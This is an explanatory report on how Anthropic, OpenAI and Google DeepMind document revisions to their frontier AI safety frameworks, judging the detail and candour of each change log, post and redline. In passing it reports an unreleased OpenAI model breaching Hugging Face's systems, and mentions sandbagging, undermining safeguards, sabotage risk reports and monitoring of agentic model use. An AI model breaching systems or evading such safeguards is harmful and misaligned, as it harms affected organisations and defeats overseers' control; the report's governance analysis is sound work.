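# Change logs and version notes published with frontier AI safety frameworks

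## The three safety frameworks and the notes published with their revisions

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. The company names the capabilities it regards as dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and states which protections a model must have once it reaches that threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a beta of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their documents, and most revisions came with a change note, meaning any account of what had changed.

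The companies' frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Other rules cover lesser misuse. The companies adopted the frameworks voluntarily, though legislators in California and New York have since passed laws requiring such frameworks.

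### What a threshold does

A threshold is a level of model capability that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses the term capability thresholds, and OpenAI uses High and Critical capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly uses Critical Capability Level, and the company has since added a tier below it for risks that are significant but not severe.

In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches High in cybersecurity when it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A model reaches Critical when, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws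 in many hardened real-world systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. It reports the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper work such as trials by human experts. The group then recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed, and the company's leadership decides.

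OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### Why a revision matters

OpenAI defined the threshold that Astra crossed, judged that Astra had crossed it, and sets the standard that Astra must now meet. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, contains no Critical standard. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level.

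By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On August 18, two weeks before it classed Astra as Critical, the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited early evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that it had largely drawn up in 2023. Constantin (2026) also reported the rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also kept some Astra work on hold until it met a tougher security standard. To tell whether the new rules are stricter or looser than the old ones, readers will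 need either an honest account from OpenAI or a copy of the old text.

Anthropic's version 3.0 of February 2026 is the best-known case of a company dropping a safety commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

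Revising a framework is not in itself a bad sign. The companies write rules for systems that do not exist yet, and some of the rules turn out to be badly written. A policy unchanged since 2023 would by now address the wrong risks. Anthropic has reworded its AI research threshold (the level at which models can automate or greatly speed up AI research) twice since version 3.0, and concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

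The important thing about a change is whether it loosens or tightens the company's commitments, and one revision can do both. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic narrowed the group of staff entitled to a fully unredacted Risk Report (its recurring published assessment of the risk from its models) from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It also committed to disclosing when it redacts the public copy.

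Some relaxations would not appear in a change log because the framework's existing text already allows them. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it publicly acknowledges doing so, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind likewise considers the protections on other companies' models when it decides whether the remaining misuse risk from its own models is acceptable.

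### Who approves a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Google DeepMind commits only to a review by "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name.

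Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in its changelog. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to review their frameworks at least once a year, but neither promises in its clauses on updates to list what changed.

### The forms a change note takes

A change log is a list of changes by version inside the framework document. The one in Anthropic's current policy covers every version back to 1.0. OpenAI's, an appendix of twelve numbered items, covers only the changes from the beta to version 2. Google DeepMind's lists every version but itemises changes only for version 3.1.

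A web page entry is a dated paragraph on a standing page. Only Anthropic publishes these entries. Some repeat the log almost word for word, and others add to it. A post is an announcement on the company's news page or blog, usually written for a wider audience and with more explanation of the reasons for the revision.

A redline is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked against the old. As of July 1, 2026, a week before version 3.4 appeared, Anthropic's (2026) web page for the policy included redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Of all the forms of change record, a redline depends least on what the company chooses to mention, but it does not explain the changes.

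The least informative form is a list of versions with dates and links but no descriptions, like the one on Google DeepMind's public web page *Our approach to safety*.

| Framework and version | Date | Change notes |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | None (first version) |
| RSP 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Log, web page entry, post |
| RSP 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Log, web page entry |
| RSP 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Log, web page entry, redline |
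| RSP 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Log (two sentences pointing to the post), web page entry, post |
| RSP 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Log, web page entry, redline |
| RSP 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Log, web page entry, redline |
| RSP 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Log, web page entry, redline |
| RSP 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Log |
| Preparedness Framework, beta | December 2023 | None (first version) |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | April 15, 2025 | Log, post |
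| Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | None (first version) |
| Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Post, bare list of versions |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Post, bare list of versions |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Log |

The table lists fifteen versions of the three frameworks. Twelve are revisions, eight of them Anthropic's. The latest version in Anthropic's changelog was 3.4, from mid-August 2026, and the latest in Google DeepMind's list was 3.1, from late July. Version 3.4 has only a changelog entry because the table's web page entries and redlines stop at July 1. OpenAI's September 1 post on Astra still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. The count excludes any versions published in the last months of 2026.

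Developers also explain changes in the text of the frameworks themselves. OpenAI opens version 2 of its framework with a section on why it is updating the document, and a later boxed passage covers the categories it has moved or dropped. Anthropic explains the departure from its earlier approach in the introduction to the current RSP. Readers who turn straight to the change log can easily miss these passages.

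Anthropic also keeps a record of changes to a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Since version 3.0 of the RSP, part of what the company plans to do about risk has been in this roadmap, a list of dated goals that it can change without issuing a new version of the RSP. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives former goals and gives the reasons for changing them. On October 19, 2026, for example, Anthropic retired a goal on keeping its models' training in line with the principles it has published for them, and noted that it no longer routinely runs one of the checks the goal had promised. The archive is more detailed than many entries in the RSP's own log, which does not cover changes to the roadmap.

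### Detail and candour

Change notes differ in detail and candour, which are easy to confuse. Detail is how many changes a note lists and how precisely it describes them. Candour is whether the company states plainly in the note what it removed or loosened, and why.

A long change log can obscure a weakened commitment. Anthropic's log for version 2.0 has eleven headed items under an introduction that refers to "key improvements". The eighth, whose heading begins with "Clarified", states that Anthropic's lower security standard no longer includes a commitment to protect against certain attacks. The statement is plain, but someone who reads only the headings will think that Anthropic had just clarified its definitions.

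Even a note of one or two sentences can disclose that a standard has been loosened. On its web page, Anthropic described version 2.2 as amending a footnote to exclude two groups of insiders from a security standard, where the earlier text had excluded only one narrower group. The company called the revision "minor", which a reader may dispute, but the entry made clear that the standard now covered less.

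The log entry for version 3.0 is short on both counts. In it, Anthropic calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post. The post is also a change note, so it would be unfair to judge the company's candour about that revision by the entry alone. But the log shouldn't get credit for information that readers can find only outside the document, so it makes sense to judge both the log and the full set of notes for each version.

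Candour about a change also doesn't show whether the change was good, so a company can deserve both credit for disclosing it and criticism for making it. In a companion post to the one on trust, thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argues that it still broke them and should bear the consequences.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help in judging the quality of the notes. The notes themselves show what each company chose to mention and the words it used, but not what it left out.

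Readers have to compare the two texts to find unlisted changes, which are differences between versions that no change note mentions. The comparison is quick where Anthropic supplies a redline. It takes longer for the other revisions, and version 3.0 keeps so little of the old structure that matching the texts line by line is hardly possible. A comparison also doesn't show why a passage changed, and sometimes it doesn't show whether the new wording means anything different.

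The companies' other statements can give the reasons for a revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, including the revised AI research threshold and the new redaction rules. Such statements are useful, but they may appear weeks after the revision, when people have already acted on the log.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide a minimum legal standard that the companies did not set for themselves. A reader can check whether a note meets it, though a note that does may still be unhelpful.

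Counting the listed changes lets a reader compare companies and years, but it treats unequal items as equal. Google DeepMind lists six changes for version 3.1, Anthropic five for 3.4 and OpenAI twelve for version 2, yet one of OpenAI's items both removes persuasion from the framework and moves nuclear risks to a lower category. The total therefore depends on whether one counts the items as the company numbered them or the changes within them. A count also measures detail far better than candour, which a reader can assess only by reading each note's wording.

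## What Anthropic's change notes record

Anthropic keeps two running records of changes to its RSP. The change log at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is about three pages long and has a dated entry for every version since September 2023. The RSP web page also lists dated entries, newest first. In April 2026 Anthropic promised on that page to log future changes in both places.

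The change log has the firmer basis because the policy requires Anthropic to keep one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) already committed the company to recording any differences in a change log and publishing each new version before the changes took effect. The current policy is slightly looser, allowing Anthropic to publish changes on the day they take effect.

Anthropic announced the web page in the log entry for version 2.0. It planned to use the page for summaries of past safety reports and future plans as well as revisions, so some of the page's notices are not in the log, including two from early 2026. In February Anthropic posted a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In March it announced new rules for staff who report breaches of the RSP. The rules added reporting channels and let employees ask informally about possible violations.

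### How the log and the web page differ

The log's entries for versions 3.2 and 3.3 match the web page's almost word for word. The log alone is enough for versions 2.1 and 2.2, and the web page has slightly more for version 3.0. A reader needs both records only for versions 2.0 and 3.1.

| Version | Log | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Eleven headed changes, most with a reason | Plans for future safeguards and lessons from the first year, with three changes in passing |
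| 2.1 | New thresholds, a commitment to review them, and a dropped promise | The same, without the dropped promise |
| 2.2 | One wider exclusion, with the reasoning | The exclusion, with a pointer to the log |
| 3.0 | Two sentences and a link to a post | A link to the post and the names of two new kinds of document |
| 3.1 | Three changes | Two of the three, with an example of wording that readers had found unclear |
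| 3.2 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |
| 3.3 | Three changes in one sentence | The same |

The log is very uneven in length. Anthropic wrote more than 700 words about version 2.0 and 21 about the rewrite in version 3.0.

The web page entry for version 2.0 is longer still, but most of it describes non-binding plans for Anthropic's next tier of safeguards rather than changes to the policy. The plans included four layers of filtering and monitoring and seventeen security controls, one of which was to plant fake model weights (the files that make up a trained model) as bait for intruders. In October 2024, the web page did not mention that Anthropic had just dropped one of its triggers for stronger safeguards.

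The web page is sometimes the better source. In the log for version 3.1, Anthropic describes its change to the AI research threshold only in general terms, but on the web page it quotes the phrase that caused confusion and gives the two ways of reading it.

### Version 2.0, change by change

The October 2024 entry is still the most detailed in the log. It has eleven headings, and under most of them Anthropic gives the old rule, the new rule and a reason for the change.

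The entry first records a change in the meaning of AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic had used the term for both classes of model and their safeguards. From version 2.0 it referred only to the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. ASL-2 was the standard for Anthropic's models at the time, and ASL-3 was the next standard up. Anthropic made the change to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad classes of model. The redefinition by itself neither loosened nor tightened the policy.

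Version 2.0 of the RSP loosened the autonomous replication threshold, which covered models that could, roughly, keep copies of themselves running without human help. Under the first RSP, a model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made the threshold a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer believed that these capabilities, at the level it had first set, called for ASL-3.

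Anthropic tightened the policy by adding the AI research threshold because it feared that models past this point could cause advances too fast for it to evaluate the risks. The old trigger became a checkpoint that gives early warning of the new threshold. Version 2.2 describes this checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that falls short of it counts as below the AI research thresholds without further testing. Anthropic also aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

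Three items deal with testing. Anthropic had previously relied on tests that it specified in advance and its board approved. Version 2.0 instead required it to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The burden of proof is on the company, and version 2.2 requires it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot make the case. But outsiders no longer have a fixed pass mark, and the board no longer approves the tests.

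The second testing change clearly loosened the schedule for full assessments. Anthropic had carried them out every three months, and it extended the interval to six months' worth of improvements made after a model's initial training. It found that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. A fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with gains in algorithms, would also trigger an assessment. The entry gives the old interval in brackets but doesn't make clear whether the fourfold trigger was new.

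Anthropic also loosened its testing rules by removing two figures. The old policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) and for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. Anthropic instead promised to match the effort it would expect from real adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. It argued that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. The argument about the buffer is fair, since a figure that nobody can measure offers little protection. But replacing the 1% figure with "match expected efforts" removed a requirement that a reviewer could have checked and substituted one that a reviewer can't.

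Anthropic also replaced its list of specific ASL-3 safeguards with overall standards to meet, so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. The security standard in version 2.2 requires Anthropic to be highly protected against non-state attackers who try to steal model weights. Such a standard can demand more than a list, because a company can take every listed measure and still be vulnerable to theft. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the standard, so on balance the change gave the company more discretion. The current policy goes further and no longer lists controls for future capability levels, because Anthropic finds such lists "overly rigid".

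In the eighth item, under the heading that begins with "Clarified", Anthropic wrote that it had dropped scaled attacks and distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs, from its ASL-2 security standard. Its reason was that models kept under ASL-2 had not yet reached harmful thresholds. It also wrote that it had clarified which attackers the ASL-3 standard covers, but it didn't name any of them. Someone reading only the log would not have learned until the version 2.2 entry, seven months later, that the ASL-3 standard had excluded certain highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

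Anthropic also relaxed the ASL-3 rules for trusted users. Any system open to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, a combination of access controls and monitoring was enough. In the log, Anthropic gave little reason for this beyond the different settings in which people use the models. On the web page, it explained that safety testers, for example, may need a model with adjusted safeguards. It planned to vet such partners for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their work, and it regarded the vetting as compensation for the weaker safeguards.

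The last two items tightened the policy. Anthropic introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which give the people who decide whether to release a model the evidence on the model and its protections. It expected the reports to give those people a fuller picture and make feedback easier to get. It also expanded the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer, added internal critique and outside expert input to its assessments, and set up the public web page. The accountability item is the vaguest of the eleven, since Anthropic refers to "a number of changes" to its earlier procedures without giving any of the old rules.

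On this reading, six of the eleven items loosened the policy, three tightened it, the affirmative case did some of both, and the redefinition of ASL did neither. The items differ greatly in importance, and a new threshold for AI research could matter more than several changes to the testing rules combined.

### New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Each of the version's three changes tightened the policy. The log entry is a single sentence that gives no reasons, and readers have to find the old rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect four weeks earlier.

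Under version 3.1, Anthropic had to commission an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a model past the AI research threshold and the public copy left out so much that outsiders couldn't judge the conclusions. The Trust can now request a review of any Risk Report, or part of one, even if those conditions aren't met. The review may be public or private, but the log entry does not mention the private option.

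Anthropic previously chose its reviewers "in consultation with" the board and the Trust. It must still consult the board, but it now needs the Trust's approval. This approval power is probably the most valuable of the three, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones.

The third change requires regular briefings for the Trust on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. Version 3.1 already required Anthropic to send the Trust each approved Risk Report, but the briefings can take place while the company is still making its plans. Anthropic wrote in the log that the update "formalizes" the briefings, which suggests that it was already giving them. The policy does not specify how often they must take place.

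### Risk Reports in version 3.4

The July 2026 entry has five numbered items. The first revises the AI research threshold, and the other four change the rules for Risk Reports.

The second change cuts the guaranteed readership of the full report to 200 employees. Other staff with regular clearance now receive a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic explained that some information relevant to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. That is a reasonable concern for a document that describes a company's defences. But 200 is a fixed minimum, so the guaranteed share of staff will shrink as Anthropic hires, and the policy does not set out how the company will choose the readers.

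This loosening also weakens a check elsewhere in the policy. One of the two conditions for a compulsory external review is that the public copy is "significantly redacted", and Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Trust decide whether it is. The policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if they think the public version hides too much. Fewer employees are now guaranteed to be able to do so, and Anthropic did not mention this consequence in the log.

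The third item introduces a coverage date for Risk Reports. They used to cover every model publicly available at the time of publication, and now cover those available on a date up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and expects this to be easier if staff do not have to work in last-minute developments. The change loosens the requirement modestly. A report may omit a model released two weeks earlier, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if that model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic did not make the same change in the introduction to version 3.4, where it still promises information on its models "at the time of publication".

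The fourth item tightens the policy by requiring Anthropic to disclose redactions. Anthropic noted in the log that its previous report already met this standard, so the new rule turns an existing practice into an obligation. The rule is somewhat stronger than its description in the log, where Anthropic wrote that it would disclose its redactions "at a high level". In the policy, the company promises to disclose the existence of every redaction and to aim to give a brief justification for each, and only the justifications may be high-level.

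The fifth item allows Anthropic to split an external review among several reviewers, as long as each part of the unredacted report goes to at least one of them. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, but it is best classed as a mild loosening. The earlier text provided for sharing "the Risk Report" with one or more reviewers, which most people would take to mean the whole report. Splitting the work helps because few organizations have experts in both biological weapons and AI misalignment. However, it also means that no outsider may read the whole report, and the overall conclusion about risk depends on all of its parts.

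### Old entries and redlines

A change log is useful as a history only if the company leaves the old entries alone. Anthropic's entries up to version 2.2 read the same in the 2025 document as in version 3.4, including the unusual spelling "adaption", apart from two trivial edits. By version 3.1, Anthropic had changed "Board of Directors" to "Board" in the entry for version 2.0, and it later replaced the letter x in "4x" and "6x" with a multiplication sign.

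Anthropic has kept the old entries, so most of the log now describes rules that no longer exist. Version 3.0, for example, removed the ASL standards for future models. The log first describes in detail how Anthropic built up a system of safeguards by 2025, then covers the rewrite in two sentences, then lists adjustments to the new system. Anthropic explains the connection between the two systems in a post linked from the version 3.0 entry.

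Redlines can make up for a thin log entry, but Anthropic has not published one for every revision. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 have none. Anthropic began publishing redlines with version 2.2 in May 2025 and did so for every revision up to version 3.3, except version 3.0. That version was a rewrite that changed nearly everything, so a redline would have been of little use.

The lack of a redline is more regrettable for version 2.1 than for version 2.0. Version 2.1 was a small revision that would have been easy to mark up, and a redline would have shown visitors to the web page that the revision dropped a promise, which the page's entry doesn't mention. The log entry for version 2.0 is detailed enough to serve as a guide to the old text, which the web page links to.

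It is uncertain whether Anthropic published a redline with version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Readers can compare the versions themselves because Anthropic keeps the earlier ones on its web page, but this takes much longer than reading a marked-up copy.

### The Roadmap's update record

Anthropic records changes to the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap separately from changes to the RSP. In the RSP, it describes these as public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has accepted that falling short of the goals would "reflect poorly" on it. thezvi guesses that the company left the goals out of the RSP because they are updated often.

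Anthropic (2026) keeps a numbered list of updates on the Roadmap page, with dates and reasons. Its archive, *Previous goals* (2026), gives the full text of each replaced goal, the date the company set it, its target date, its status and an explanation of what happened. Readers can therefore compare the old and new wording of a goal on one page, which they cannot do with the RSP's log.

The RSP web page covers only some of these changes. Anthropic reported the first two completed goals in its April 2 entry there, but posted nothing about the next changes, on May 5, even though one of them postponed a target. The May 5 changes appear only in the Roadmap's own record.

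The postponed target belonged to one of Anthropic's "moonshot" security projects, an attempt to simulate its work under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls. In April the company set a May 15 deadline for the first phase, which was to list the necessary components and estimate their cost. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30. Anthropic explained that it had shifted the resources to a broader security goal, where it expected greater benefits. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Few entries in the RSP's log describe the company's doubts as frankly. In June the page's heading for the project still gave September 15 as one of two targets, although that date appears in neither the explanation nor the archived goal.

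Also on May 5, Anthropic removed its goal on data retention, or how long it keeps records of what customers do with its models. In March, three days before the deadline, it had finished the internal report that the goal required. It had promised to set a new goal within six weeks or announce that it would not. It decided not to set one, explaining that a major project on data retention was under way and that other internal processes would keep the work moving. Anthropic kept its promise, but outsiders lost a dated target that they could have held it to.

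The July 10 update, like the eighth item of version 2.0, describes a loosening as a clarification. Anthropic publishes a constitution, which sets out the principles it wants Claude to follow, and had aimed to update the public copy within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The 90 days now run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. The new wording is more precise, but it also makes the period start later. The two versions are next to each other in the archive, where anyone can compare them.

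On October 19 Anthropic removed three goals from the Roadmap. The best documented was an internal red-teaming method that would match all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic finished this goal almost three months early. It compared an automated system with bounties it ran between April 20 and September 11, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Across the 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in one. It took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. These figures come from Anthropic, which has promised a fuller account.

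Anthropic was less successful with its goal on upholding the constitution, which it retired 18 days after the target date. It admitted that it had not red-teamed its arguments about alignment as extensively as it had intended. It had also stopped the routine checks of its training data because they had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. A later re-run found nothing either. That is a reasonable basis for ending the checks, but Anthropic alone judged whether they were any good.

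Anthropic marked the moonshot goal as completed, although it said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project on extreme security. It built prototype environments and an inventory of controls, but set aside the physical security controls to do other work. The archived goal lists physical controls as part of the planned simulation, so "completed" is generous.

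## What OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's change notes record

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published only one itemised list of changes. OpenAI put its list in an appendix to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added one to version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework a year later. Both companies have also explained changes in posts. Since August 2026, OpenAI appears to have announced its new safety practices only in posts.

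### OpenAI's twelve items

The log covers the sixteen months between the beta and version 2. OpenAI calls the twelve items "key changes", so it does not claim that the list is complete. It says it revised the framework to apply what it had learned and prepare for much more capable models. OpenAI did not group the items, but they fall into five areas: scope, thresholds, testing, safeguards and governance.

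Three items in OpenAI's change log concern scope. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" risk of harm that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available before frontier AI. OpenAI does not explain in the log why it chose these five criteria, but it credits Meta's safety framework as a partial source in a footnote elsewhere in the framework.

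OpenAI used the criteria to choose three Tracked Categories, the areas in which a model can cross a threshold: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new tier, Research Categories. The other four areas in that tier are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI says these areas need work now even though they do not meet the criteria, and promises to develop tests for them with outside experts. Because the new tier has no High or Critical thresholds, the move loosened the rules on nuclear risks. OpenAI does not explain the move in the log, but says in a boxed note earlier in the framework that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

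Two items concern thresholds. In one, OpenAI clarifies how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate, and adds that reducing a risk doesn't generally require a less capable model. In the other, it defines High as a capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that opens a new route with no ready precedent. It also removes the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they played no part in its day-to-day preparedness work.

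In the single item on testing, OpenAI promises more detail on how it draws out a model's full abilities, with the aim of testing a version close to the most that attackers could get out of the model. OpenAI also names its automated tests "scalable evaluations" and the deeper work "deep dives", which are partly meant to check the automated results. Without the beta, a reader can't tell how much of this is a new commitment and how much is a fuller description of what OpenAI already did.

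The first of four items on safeguards introduces guidelines for each type of risk, since OpenAI expects different dangers to need different protections. In version 2, for example, a model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs stronger security but not the further protections that OpenAI requires in cybersecurity. OpenAI also introduces Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports to inform its decisions about models that could pose severe risks. In a footnote elsewhere, it acknowledges that these are similar to the reports Anthropic had introduced six months earlier.

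In the beta, OpenAI tracked the level of each risk before and after it applied protections. In the log's item on how well safeguards work, it calls re-running its capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach" and promises a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. It doesn't explain the flaw, but presumably a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on such tests even if a skilled attacker could get around the refusals. OpenAI files this change of method under "Clarify", but it probably tightened the policy. The last of the four items covers safety drills.

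The two governance items cover what OpenAI may do if a competitor releases a dangerous model, and the role of the Safety Advisory Group. In the second, OpenAI doesn't describe the old procedure or give a reason for clarifying it, so the item is more a summary of the current rules than a record of a change.

### Persuasion and safety drills

OpenAI was open about removing persuasion. It wrote in the log that it would handle the risks "outside the Preparedness Framework" through the Model Spec (the public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave), its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, such as influence operations. Fortune (2025) described the new arrangements the day after OpenAI published version 2.

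In the log, OpenAI implies a reason for the removal by saying it updated its categories "accordingly" after setting the five criteria. It is more explicit in the boxed note, where it argues that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. It also mentions its work with C2PA, which develops standards for tracing the origin of digital content, and its support for state laws in Florida and California. OpenAI doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails, though in the note it refers to its definition of severe harm.

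thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects this argument. He accepts that society must respond to persuasive AI, but not that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He quotes the beta's Critical threshold for persuasion, which covered content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on it. The objection has force, because it is hard to see why the harm from such a model would fall short of severe. Five months after OpenAI dropped the category, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework, although it called the threshold exploratory.

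Naming a risk's new location is useful only if readers can follow it there. The log links to the Model Spec of May 2024, while the boxed note links to the February 2025 version, so readers who use only the log would find an outdated text. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including human agency and honesty, and conceded that its current models did not yet fully reflect them. OpenAI's process for approving changes to the Preparedness Framework does not cover the Model Spec, and the framework's log will not record changes to the Spec.

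In a separate item on safety drills, OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize" them because it was turning to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work. "Deprioritize" could mean holding fewer drills or none. Version 2 doesn't mention drills anywhere else, so it no longer commits OpenAI to holding them.

OpenAI deserves credit for listing the removal of the drills, which few readers would have noticed otherwise. But it doesn't explain in the log what the drills involved or how often it was supposed to hold them, so readers can't judge what was lost. The reason it gives is also incomplete. A drill normally rehearses how people respond to an emergency, whereas red-teaming looks for weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI could do more red-teaming and still be badly prepared for an emergency.

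### The log and the announcement post

OpenAI announced version 2 on the same day in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post that describes the changes as "targeted improvements". Its six main points cover the five criteria, the new categories, the two thresholds, automated testing, competitors' releases and the Safeguards Reports. The post covers persuasion as plainly as the log does, in much the same words.

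The post doesn't mention two other removals, safety drills and the testing method that OpenAI had come to regard as flawed. It lists nuclear and radiological risks among the Research Categories without mentioning that OpenAI had moved them there from the Tracked Categories. Someone who read only the post would probably conclude that persuasion was all that OpenAI had dropped.

OpenAI explains two changes more fully in the post than in the log. In the post, it says that the Capabilities Report used to be called the "Preparedness Scorecard". In the log, it says it is establishing both kinds of report, which makes a renamed document look new. The post also explains that OpenAI needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which no longer required a major training run.

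### A revision announced but not published

OpenAI said it expected to update version 2 before any model reached the Critical level. This was not a firm promise, but it mattered because the company had written detailed safeguards only for the High level. In May 2026, when it introduced a separate document on legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

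On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI announced stricter security, monitoring of all Astra's agentic uses, and a pause in internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. It did not announce a revision of the framework, and it presented the existing text as a guide that had already served it well in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

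On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. The headline of Constantin's report put this more strongly, as "rewriting its safety rules". OpenAI said it aimed to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect the capabilities of future models and the settings in which they operate. It also wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It gave no date and named no rule that it planned to change.

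Most of the August 18 post describes changes OpenAI had already made, and it is a better change note than most of the 2025 log. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns through rewards, and had not covered all work in which models use tools. It now required monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for any use of Astra with tools.

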